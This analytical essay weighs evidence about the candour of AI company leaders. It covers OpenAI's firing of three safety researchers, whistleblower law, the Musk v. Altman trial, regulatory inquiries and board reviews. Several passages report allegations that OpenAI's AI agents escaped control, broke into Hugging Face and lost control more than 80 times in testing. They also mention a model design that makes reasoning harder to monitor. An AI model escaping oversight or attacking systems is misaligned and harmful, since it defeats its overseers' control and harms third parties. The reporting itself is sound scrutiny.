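On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of how its agents broke into Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside group OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

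Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which retells a Wall Street Journal report, traces the dismissals to a September article about OpenAI's Astra model. The article described a design that improves performance but makes the model's reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected a leak, and its security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research. Some had reportedly set their messages to him to disappear.

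The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. On 8 October they published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, in which they also deny being the article's source. They argue that the article undermined their efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits for models that nobody can monitor. That is a fair reason to doubt that they went to a journalist, but it doesn't show what they discussed with Greenblatt.

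Each of them reports a different reason for the dismissal. Korbak says OpenAI cited the way he had communicated with METR but did not say what he had done wrong. Balesni says he was told in his exit call that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, with the implication that he had leaked intellectual property. He was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

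Wang says the reason she was given was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and its IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She says she accidentally opened a sensitive message because the executive's emails were mixed with her own, and that she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI's public explanation has been consistent but vague. On 1 October it said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". On 9 October it said "a thorough investigation" had found that they broke clear policies, as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI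 risks* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR.

In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI added that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. This implies that some of the mishandling involved such a group, which fits what Korbak says he was told.

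Korbak says OpenAI put nothing about his dismissal in writing. This is weak evidence against the company, because Californian employers can usually dismiss people without giving a reason, and lawyers often advise them to say little. Balesni has publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns. OpenAI could do this without making any secrets public, so confidentiality is a poor reason to refuse.

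OpenAI stated its general position in an internal memo that it shared with NPR, in which an unnamed research leader told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The statement doesn't help outsiders judge whether this is true, because a company that did fire employees for raising concerns would write the same thing.

On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the "apparent whistleblowers". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. Asking what happened to employees who broke the same rules but had never raised safety concerns would have been at least as useful. The lawmakers set a deadline of 13 November,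 but a letter from individual members of Congress has no legal force.

### Which records would settle the dispute

The two accounts make different predictions about records that OpenAI should hold:

| Record | If OpenAI is right | If the researchers are right |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on outside contacts in force last summer | A clear written rule forbade what Korbak and Balesni did | The rules allowed it, or OpenAI was still writing them |
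| Balesni's messages to managers and the materials he shared | Managers didn't know, or secrets remained in the materials | Managers knew, and he had removed the secrets |
| Mailbox logs and Wang's requests to IT | She read several sensitive emails, or never asked to lose access | She opened one, reported it at once, and had already asked |
| The investigators' findings and messages between those who decided | Proof of violations came before the decision | Complaints about METR or the researchers' views came first |
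| Earlier cases of similar violations | Others lost their jobs too | Others got a warning |

The answers may differ between the three cases. Wang's should be the easiest to resolve, because computer systems normally record when someone asks for access to be removed and which emails they open. The Signal chats may be the hardest, since some messages may no longer exist.

Disappearing messages would help someone leak secrets, but many people who work on security use them routinely. Using them also destroys evidence that could clear an innocent person. OpenAI could reasonably object to staff deleting work conversations during an investigation, even if the conversations contained no secrets. However, it has not said publicly that this was the violation.

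Both accounts could also be partly right. OpenAI may have sincerely been looking for a leak and settled on the people who talked most to outsiders. The fact that all three worked on safety is weak evidence about OpenAI's motive. It would be unlikely by chance, with odds of 1 in 8,000 if safety staff made up one in twenty employees, but nobody looking for a leak to a safety researcher would choose at random.

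In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies publicly called for slower development of the most advanced systems. Korbak and colleagues count 394 from OpenAI. If OpenAI dismissed people simply for worrying about safety, these signatories would have been easier targets. However, the petition revealed no secrets, and some AI executives were also calling for a slowdown, so OpenAI could easily tolerate it. A company may tolerate general warnings and still punish an employee who helps an outsider understand a particular failure.

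None of the public accounts shows that Altman made the decision to dismiss the three, and Korbak says the head of safety told him that OpenAI no longer trusted him. The dismissals are therefore weak evidence about Altman's honesty, whichever account is true. A better test is whether OpenAI keeps the promise Altman made on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The three fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal to end or narrow its work with METR, while OpenAI says its commitment stands. Evaluators can tell the public how much access they get.

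### Other critics who lost their jobs

OpenAI had a similar dispute earlier, in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He had previously sent the board a memo criticising the company's security. According to his account, relayed by thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, OpenAI told him the memo was the reason he was fired rather than warned. If OpenAI did tell him that, it would be strong evidence of retaliation, because the company would have admitted punishing him more harshly for being a critic. Aschenbrenner is the only public source for this claim.

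The Wall Street Journal reported, according to the radio station KFGO, that in early 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow AI erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, and she called the allegation "absolutely false".

In each of these cases, OpenAI accused a critic of misconduct and the critic denied it. These similarities don't establish a pattern, because any company would cite misconduct, whether or not that was its real reason, and most people would deny it. Journalists are also far more likely to report the dismissal of a safety researcher than that of a salesperson who mishandled a file. Three disputes in three years are enough reason to ask OpenAI how it punishes similar violations by other staff, but outsiders can't infer the answer from the disputes alone.

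SpaceX's reason for dismissing staff was clearer. In June 2022 several employees circulated an open letter that described Musk's public behaviour as "a frequent source of distraction and embarrassment". SpaceX dismissed people involved in it, and its president, Gwynne Shotwell, told staff that the letter had made colleagues feel pressured and that the company had no need for "overreaching activism". In 2024 US labour officials accused SpaceX of dismissing eight people illegally. The company contested the charge and their agency's power to hear it. The episode is good evidence that openly criticising Musk was dangerous to an employee's career, but it does not show that he is dishonest.

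Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. In February 2021 Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. Both women worked outside DeepMind, so these cases provide almost no evidence about Hassabis.

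The allegation that involves Zuckerberg most closely comes from Attaullah Baig, a former security manager at WhatsApp, which Meta owns. In a 2025 lawsuit, he said he had warned Zuckerberg directly about security failings and that Meta then retaliated against him. Meta said it had dismissed him for poor performance. His written warnings and performance reviews should be dated, so a court could check whether the bad reviews began only after he complained.

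Anthropic apparently did not punish the current staff who publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon. This is mildly reassuring, but the staff said little that the company had not already said in its stock market filing. A better test would be how it treats an employee who contradicts Amodei about something he has told investors or Congress.

### Who the law protects, and when

Protection depends heavily on whom an employee tells. California's general whistleblower law covers reports to a government agency, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, provided the employee reasonably believes the information reveals a breach of the law.

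SB 53, the Californian law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, protects some employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. The law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who discovers the same danger would have to rely on other laws.

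Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Nolan, said he knew of no law that protects disclosures to private AI safety organisations, and he thought there "probably shouldn't be" one. He wrote before the three researchers had given their side, and withheld judgment on whether OpenAI was right to dismiss them.

The three say that talking to outside groups was part of their jobs and that they stayed within their instructions. They do not claim a legal right to take secrets to METR or Redwood, so Casar slightly misdescribed their defence by calling them whistleblowers. They needed whistleblower protection only if OpenAI had not authorised the conversations, and in that case existing law would probably not help them.

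Their warnings inside the company are different. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had campaigned internally to keep AI systems' workings visible. If they told managers about a danger that SB 53 covers, and could show that this contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. To meet that demanding standard, OpenAI would have to produce many of the records in the table.

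The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would protect far more people. It would cover contractors as well as employees who report security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. The report would have to go to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor, so a message to METR would not be covered. Companies could not make staff waive these rights or take disputes about them to private arbitration.

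The European Union's whistleblower directive allows more public disclosure. Workers can report to their employer or the authorities, and can go public if an authority fails to act in time or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. Since August 2026 the directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. But it works through member states' national laws, so a researcher dismissed in San Francisco probably could not use it. It also does not clearly cover a private message to a safety group, which is neither an authority nor the public.

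### The case for confidentiality

There is a reasonable case for Bullock's opinion. Anyone can set up an AI safety organisation, including a competitor or a foreign government, and private organisations have no general duty to protect what they learn. If the law protected every disclosure to these organisations, a company could not dismiss an employee for giving its most valuable designs to a careless one.

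AI companies also have reason to fear spying. According to Free Press Journal, the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. Nobody has publicly connected the three researchers with that case, but it may help explain why the security team was so suspicious.

Secrecy can also serve safety. If Astra's design makes models more capable and harder to monitor, publicising it could encourage competitors to copy it, which the three researchers say they were trying to prevent.

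Secrecy also protects the accused, some of whom will be innocent, and anyone whose private messages an investigation uncovers. So a company might rightly refuse to publish its investigators' report, but it could still show the report to its independent directors or to a regulator.

The argument is much weaker when the recipient is a public official. A 2016 federal law lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law. For outside evaluators, the obvious solution is a written rule on what information staff may share and with whom. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups, and OpenAI says it agrees with their recommendations. Until OpenAI publishes such a rule, outsiders can't tell whether a researcher it dismisses has broken it.

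### Do the internal channels work?

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the scandal over its exit agreements. Staff can report problems to managers, the legal department or an anonymous hotline, and the policy forbids retaliation. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only leading AI company to have published its whistleblowing policy in full. Publishing the policy is useful, but the policy didn't prevent the 2026 dispute, because each side can claim to have followed it.

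Since 2024, Anthropic's scaling policy has given staff a way to report suspected violations of the policy anonymously. Staff can take complaints about the official in charge of it to the board. In its 2025 safety framework, xAI promised whistleblower protection to staff who tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. Google and Meta rely mainly on general codes of conduct that forbid retaliation.

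California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to have an internal channel for staff to raise concerns, so having one is no longer evidence of a leader's good intentions there. Developers must let covered staff report anonymously, update those who report every month on the investigation, and generally inform officers and directors of reports at least once a quarter. That would make it harder for a chief executive to claim never to have heard of a serious warning.

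There is little evidence that staff use the channels for raising concerns. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised annual figures on reports under SB 53, though these could be low if staff are afraid to report. Without such figures, outsiders learn about internal warnings mainly when someone leaks them.

One leaked example reveals more than any of the policies. According to a New York Times report cited in the House Democrats' October letter, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. The employees could raise the problem, but their warning apparently changed little.

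That answer could have been honest, however bad the decision was. The question of candour arises later, with OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar. Constantin reports that OpenAI did not mention the two warnings in that reply. Whether the omission was misleading depends on what Casar had asked and whether the people who wrote or approved the reply knew about the warnings. Reading Casar's first letter, OpenAI's reply and the employees' messages would settle most of this.

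## Sworn testimony, court documents and official filings

Casar could only ask OpenAI for its employees' messages, but a court can order a company to hand them over. In a US lawsuit, this happens during discovery, when each side can force the other to produce documents and answer questions under oath. The documents are often better evidence than the answers because people usually wrote them before they knew a dispute was coming.

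Cross-examination also makes questions harder to evade. A leader who gives a journalist a prepared line can usually expect the conversation to move on. In court, the opposing lawyer has often read the leader's emails, can keep asking, and can ask the judge to order an answer. A witness who knowingly lies under oath about something that matters to the case also commits perjury, which carries up to five years in prison under federal law. Prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges over civil cases, but the threat should still discourage lies that a document could expose.

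People may write even private messages with an outside reader in mind. In February 2012 Zuckerberg told his finance chief by email that one purpose of buying companies such as Instagram was to neutralise a potential competitor. About 45 minutes later he wrote again to say he hadn't meant he would buy them to prevent competition. The second email may have been an honest clarification, or he may have realised how the first would look to a regulator.

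### What discovery brought out in Musk v. Altman

The trial ran in a federal court in Oakland from late April to 18 May 2026. Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had broken a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit and had enriched themselves. They replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk knew this.

Musk's most damaging exhibit was a set of private notes by Brockman. Fortune (2026) quotes an entry from September 2017, when the founders were arguing over control of a possible for-profit company: "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon". Brockman then asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. That November, he and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. Brockman later wrote that if they were turning it into a for-profit three months later, "it was a lie".

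No interview would have produced these notes. They are strong evidence that Brockman doubted the assurance when Musk received it, but much weaker evidence of what Altman believed. The condition Brockman set himself was also not strictly met, because OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, well over a year after the assurance. OpenAI accused Musk of quoting selectively, and in January 2026 it published longer extracts from documents of the period. According to notes of one 2017 call, Musk himself talked about turning the nonprofit into some kind of corporation.

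Musk's lawyers also showed the court a list of Altman's stakes in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) gives the largest as $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion Energy, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing. Outsiders already knew about some of these investments, but not what they were worth at the end of 2025.

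Altman testified that he generally recused himself from decisions in which he had a conflict of interest. According to GeekWire, he also acknowledged spending "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power. He did this while chairing Helion's board. He could easily recuse himself from one negotiation, but hardly from the whole subject of energy. Having a conflict of interest is not lying, so the list of his holdings bears on his honesty only when compared with what he told OpenAI's directors about them. Taylor testified that Altman had been forthright.

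### Altman and Musk on their own honesty

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, opened his questioning by asking Altman, "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman answered, "I believe so" (Gold, Delouya and Eadicicco, *'Are you completely trustworthy?'*). OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that Molo then asked whether Altman always told the truth. Altman said, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not." When Molo asked whether business associates had called him a liar, Altman replied, "I have heard people say that."

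A witness's answer about whether they have ever lied is very weak evidence of their integrity. Nearly everyone has lied at some point, so an honest witness and a well-coached dishonest one would both admit it.

Questions about particular events were more useful. Altman testified that he never received money from OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had controlled it temporarily, for tax reasons, because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity (Lopatto, 2026). Bank and tax records could confirm or contradict most of this testimony.

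There was a clearer discrepancy between Musk's testimony and his earlier public claim. In 2023 he posted that he had donated about $100 million to OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* quotes his answer under oath: "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million". The phrase "strict monetary terms" suggests that he thought other contributions, such as his time and reputation, should count. But his post was about a donation, and the figure he gave was more than two and a half times the amount he testified to.

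OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, also suggested that Musk's trial testimony did not match his earlier statements under oath, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Musk complained that Savitt's questions were "designed to trick me essentially". Lawyers do ask yes-or-no questions that leave no room for an explanation, which is why a witness's own lawyer can question him again afterwards. Judging an answer from the transcript therefore requires reading both rounds of questioning.

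Ars Technica's *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial* (2026) contrasts Altman, who stayed fairly calm during his four hours on the stand, with Musk, who sometimes lost his temper during his three days. People are bad at detecting lies from demeanour, so this contrast should hardly affect anyone's view of which man was truthful.

### "Character assassination"

OpenAI's lead lawyer told reporters that Musk's team had resorted to "character assassination" of Altman instead of proving its claims, The Standard reports. Altman's lawyers also filed a brief complaining of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", according to Tech Brew. The judge did stop Molo from bringing up a New Yorker profile of Altman.

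The complaint is partly fair. Molo's job was to win, and he had no duty to look for people who had found Altman honest. If an honest chief executive sends 100,000 messages and one in 10,000 looks bad when read alone, opponents will have ten exhibits. They can also quote a line without the one before it, or present an angry note as a settled opinion. They have little reason to pursue documents about people who aren't on trial, so the public now has far more of OpenAI's private papers than of Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's. That makes OpenAI's leaders look worse by comparison, whether or not they are.

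But when one side uses part of a document, federal evidence rules let the other side demand that the court hear the rest. OpenAI also had its own files and could call its own witnesses, and it had good reason to produce any message showing that Altman told Murati the truth about the safety review. The absence of such a message from the public evidence counts only slightly against him. The trial was about the nonprofit, so the lawyers may not have wanted to spend time on the review. OpenAI could also have withheld any messages in which it sought legal advice from Jason Kwon, who had been its top lawyer.

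OpenAI's lawyers were just as partisan. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) quotes Sarah Eddy telling jurors in her closing argument that every other important witness and all the documents corroborated Altman. Murati's testimony and Brockman's notes are hard to reconcile with her claim.

### Why the verdict doesn't settle the question

Molo told the jurors that if they didn't believe Altman, OpenAI could not win. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing, so they did not have to decide whether to believe Altman. The jury's role was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding the same day and dismissed Musk's claims.

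The deadline depended on when Musk knew, or should have known, enough to sue. The finding is compatible both with Altman having kept every promise and with Altman having deceived Musk, who found out and then waited too long. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), Musk said he would appeal and accused the judge of using the jury "as a fig leaf". An appeal about the deadline would not decide who told the truth either.

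A judge also did not have to decide what Zuckerberg's emails showed about why he bought Instagram in 2012. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) questioned Zuckerberg at a 2025 trial about his motives for the purchase, but the judge ruled for Meta because the agency had not shown that the company currently held a monopoly.

### Altman's answer to the Senate

On 16 May 2023, Altman testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee about how to regulate AI. When Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money, he replied, according to AIChief, "No, I'm paid enough for health insurance, I have no equity in OpenAI".

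Altman did have a small indirect interest in OpenAI through a fund run by his former firm, Y Combinator. He confirmed this at the Oakland trial, where Molo accused him of failing to disclose it to the Senate. Altman distinguishes between owning shares and having money in a fund that owns them, and maintains that he holds no equity directly. In 2024 he publicly described the interest as a tiny sliver left over from an old fund.

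OpenAI disclosed the interest publicly. Rude Vulture quotes a trial witness who said it had appeared on the company's website "for as long as I can remember", but could not recall when the board first learned of it. Archived copies of the website could show whether the disclosure came before or after the hearing.

A witness can mislead people under oath without committing perjury. In the leading case, *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer at a bankruptcy hearing had asked a film producer whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He answered that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. That was true, but he had also had a personal account in Geneva for years. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned his perjury conviction, reasoning that the lawyer should have noticed the evasion and asked again.

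Another federal law makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to the government, even without an oath. A false statement is material if it could influence an official decision. In Congress, the law covers administrative matters, such as claims for payment, and authorised investigations or reviews by committees. It also forbids hiding a material fact by a trick or scheme, but courts have generally required prosecutors to show that the person had a legal duty to reveal it.

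A prosecution of Altman would therefore face serious problems. "I have no equity" is arguably true of someone who owns only part of a fund, and nothing public shows that he was thinking of the fund when he spoke.

Candour requires more than criminal law does. Altman volunteered the remark about equity, and it encouraged senators to believe that he had no financial stake in OpenAI's success, which was not quite right. But many honest people would forget a small holding in an old fund, or think it too trivial to mention, so the remark is only weak evidence of dishonesty. The evidence would be much stronger if a briefing note had reminded him of the fund before the hearing. He could have sent the subcommittee a correction later.

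His investments in OpenAI's business partners matter more than the fund, because he could profit from OpenAI's growth through them without owning a stake in the company. But the exhibit shows the value of these investments at the end of 2025, so it does not establish what he stood to gain when he testified.

### Who gets to see official evidence

Governments can demand evidence without bringing a lawsuit first, but the public may wait years to see it.

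| Evidence | Who sees it first | When the public sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents produced in a lawsuit | The other side's lawyers | When someone files them or uses them in open court, unless the judge seals them |
| Answers to California's subpoena | The attorney general's staff | If the state uses them in court |
| Answers to the FTC | The agency's staff, and Congress if it asks | If the agency sues or announces a settlement |
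| Safety incident reports under California's SB 53 | The state's emergency services office | Only as anonymised annual totals, from 2027 |
| A confidential draft prospectus | The SEC | At least 15 days before the company begins its formal presentations to investors |
| The SEC's questions about a prospectus, and the replies | The SEC and the company | At least 20 business days after the SEC clears the offering |

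### California's subpoena and lawsuit

California's subpoena to OpenAI produced public evidence unusually fast. Attorney General Rob Bonta served it at the end of September 2026 and sued on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by assuring people that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before they attacked Hugging Face in July.

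The state also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the state reports this accurately, the admission is fairly credible because it embarrasses OpenAI. But the complaint's opening pages don't define "losing control", which could mean anything from a blocked attempt to reach a website to a break-in.

According to Bonta, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If so, that is a poor response from a company that says it wants to be open about such incidents, though companies often dispute the scope of a subpoena and hand over documents in stages. In its own account of the attack, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. The court has not yet tested any of these allegations.

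Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, but not Altman. The state can also win a claim about misleading statements under its unfair competition law without proving that anyone meant to deceive. To use the case as evidence about Altman, outsiders would need to know who approved the assurances about testing and what that person had read beforehand.

The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a company's most advanced models, or about how the company manages that risk. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their published safety frameworks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

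This law comes closest to covering what outsiders want to know, but it has gaps. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest mistake is usually not penalized. It also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, so a false statement about an ordinary break-in might not be covered. A fine of $1 million would hardly trouble any of these companies, but they might be troubled by a court's finding that they had misled the public.

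### The FTC inquiry

The FTC's inquiry covers Anthropic and other AI companies as well as OpenAI. It began in the summer and concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which draws on reports by CBS and ABC News. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic immediately responded to CBS. Washenko's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (2026) reported that the agency had sent both companies subpoenas by mid-October.

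The opening of an inquiry is almost no evidence against a leader, but the testimony and documents an agency collects could be much more valuable. Slashdot's *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product Risks* (2026) describes reported plans to seek both, including testimony from executives. Amodei could end up answering questions under oath from someone who had read Anthropic's internal messages. But the agency may close the inquiry without publishing anything, which would not show that the companies or their leaders had acted properly. Like California, the FTC can prove deception without proving intent.

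### Share offerings

A company selling shares to the American public must publish a prospectus. Anthropic (2026) filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October, and the SEC declared it effective on 18 November. The SEC does not vouch for a prospectus, so its value as evidence comes mainly from the legal liability for errors. Buyers can sue over a material falsehood or misleading omission without proving intent to deceive. The company has almost no defence, while directors and the executives who sign must show that they took reasonable care to avoid liability. Amodei therefore had a personal reason to check the prospectus, especially as Anthropic and some existing shareholders were selling about $81 billion of stock (Anthropic, 2026).

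This liability makes omitting a danger riskier than including one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counts 94 pages of risks in Anthropic's filing. Lawyers would recommend many of those warnings whatever Amodei believed, so they are weak evidence of his sincerity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, nevertheless argues that the filing plays down the danger from AI and mentions existential risk only briefly.

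Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but won't otherwise slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too. That sounds less demanding than Amodei's promise to take as long as necessary. The two could be consistent if Amodei meant that Anthropic would delay a particular model it thought unsafe while continuing to compete. Until he explains, outsiders should rely on the filing's more cautious version, because Anthropic would be easier to sue over it.

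Now that Anthropic is a listed company, Amodei can also face a fraud case if he knowingly or recklessly misleads investors in his public statements about it. In August 2018, Musk posted that he was considering taking Tesla private and had "funding secured". The SEC sued him, and he settled without admitting or denying the charge, paying $20 million and giving up Tesla's chairmanship. In a separate shareholder case, a judge ruled in 2022 that the statement was false and that Musk had made it recklessly. A jury cleared him of liability the next year. Musk said he had believed that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund would finance the deal. The judge's ruling is closer to an official finding of dishonesty than anything from the Oakland trial, though a reckless statement is not necessarily a lie.

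*OpenAI Files for IPO, One Week After Rival Anthropic* (Torres, 2026) explains that the public can read OpenAI's full draft prospectus only after the SEC's review, because the company submitted it confidentially. The prospectus should shed light on Altman's investments, since it must describe recent transactions worth more than $120,000 in which a director or executive has a direct or indirect material interest. Outsiders will be able to compare that section with the list of nine companies from the trial, and OpenAI's directors can compare it with the note that Altman sent them.

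## Board inquiries and outside evaluations

A board can investigate its chief executive without a lawsuit. It can hire a law firm, give it the company's emails, and get an answer within months. A company can also let outside researchers examine its AI systems. In both cases the company usually has some control over what the public learns, so readers need to know who commissioned the work, what they asked, what the investigators could see, who could edit the findings, and how much was made public.

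Two inquiries at OpenAI differ on all five points. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal, and METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

| | WilmerHale, 2023–24 | METR and Redwood, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who commissioned it | Two directors who joined as Altman returned | OpenAI |
| What they asked | What led to the dismissal | What the AI agents did between 26 June and 13 July, and why |
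| What the investigators saw | Over 30,000 documents and dozens of witnesses | About 1,300 records of agents at work, and nine OpenAI researchers |
| Who could edit the findings | The directors, who released a summary | OpenAI, which could remove confidential information |
| What came out | A few paragraphs | 91 pages |

### The review of Altman's dismissal

OpenAI (2023) announced that Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers would oversee the review. Both had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back. They had played no part in the dismissal, which was an advantage, but a finding that Altman had deceived the old board would have embarrassed the new one.

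According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that Altman's dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between him and the old board, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion but had hurried and had not let Altman answer their concerns. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

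None of this establishes whether Altman misled the directors. WilmerHale concluded that the board's public statement "accurately recounted" its reasons. That statement had accused Altman of not being consistently candid, so the finding means that the directors did dismiss him for that reason, not that they were right about him. The phrase about removal doesn't settle the question either, because a board may keep a chief executive who has lied to it.

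The summary also contains no finding about any particular event. The lawyers were well placed to check whether Altman had misreported Jason Kwon's advice about a safety review, as Murati says he did. They may have asked Kwon, but readers of the summary can't tell whether they did.

The review is still modest evidence in Altman's favour. If the lawyers had found proof of fraud, the directors would have risked lawsuits and their own reputations by keeping him on, so the lawyers probably found nothing that flagrant. But the directors could have published the same paragraphs even if they had heard about a dozen smaller deceptions.

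OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) quotes Taylor telling reporters that it was "simply a breakdown in trust". That sounds like a quarrel in which nobody was at fault. Trust can break down because one person lied or because the other was too suspicious, and outsiders needed to learn from the review which had happened.

It is unclear whether a full written report exists. OODA Loop wrote that the lawyers had submitted a report and that OpenAI did not publish it, but OpenAI's announcement mentions only that WilmerHale briefed the committee several times. Companies often prefer to receive such findings orally, because an opponent in court might obtain a written report. If OpenAI did so, directors who joined later would have to rely on what Taylor, Summers and the lawyers remembered or had in their notes.

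*An OA update*, a forum post from the last weeks of the review, repeated second-hand claims that the investigation covered only the firing and that the investigators weren't offering confidentiality. The first claim fits poorly with OpenAI's statement that the law firm also examined issues it had identified itself. The second is plausible, because lawyers who act for a company normally warn witnesses that the company may disclose what they say. Employees who had doubts about Altman would have been sharing them with a board that had just reinstated him.

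### Nvidia takes back Jensen Huang

Jensen Huang co-founded and runs Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. His case is a rare example of a board publicly vouching for a leader's candour, though he doesn't control a frontier AI company.

In November 2026 journalists reported that Huang had been in a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company, whom US intelligence believes to be a Chinese spy. Beijing denies this. Nvidia's independent directors opened an investigation on 8 November. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Retains Wachtell Lipton for Jensen Huang Inquiry* (2026), the board said that day that it had no reason to believe anyone had compromised company secrets or national security. Two days later Nvidia announced that the directors had hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney, and his law firm Wachtell, and Huang then resigned.

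On 17 November the board's chair, Harvey Jones, said the board did not intend to bring Jensen Huang back. Six days later, with the investigation still under way, it reinstated him unanimously. Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, reports that the shares rose by about a third that day and that President Trump took credit for the decision. Nvidia announced that, after meetings with Huang, the board "was satisfied with respect to Mr. Huang's candor". It also said that input from senior US officials had made it confident that his return posed no risk to national security.

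The board's satisfaction is very weak evidence that Huang had been candid. Investors, much of the technology industry and the president wanted him back, so the directors had nearly the same reasons to make this announcement whether or not he had been candid. Officials could advise the board about spying, but they could not vouch for what Huang had told it.

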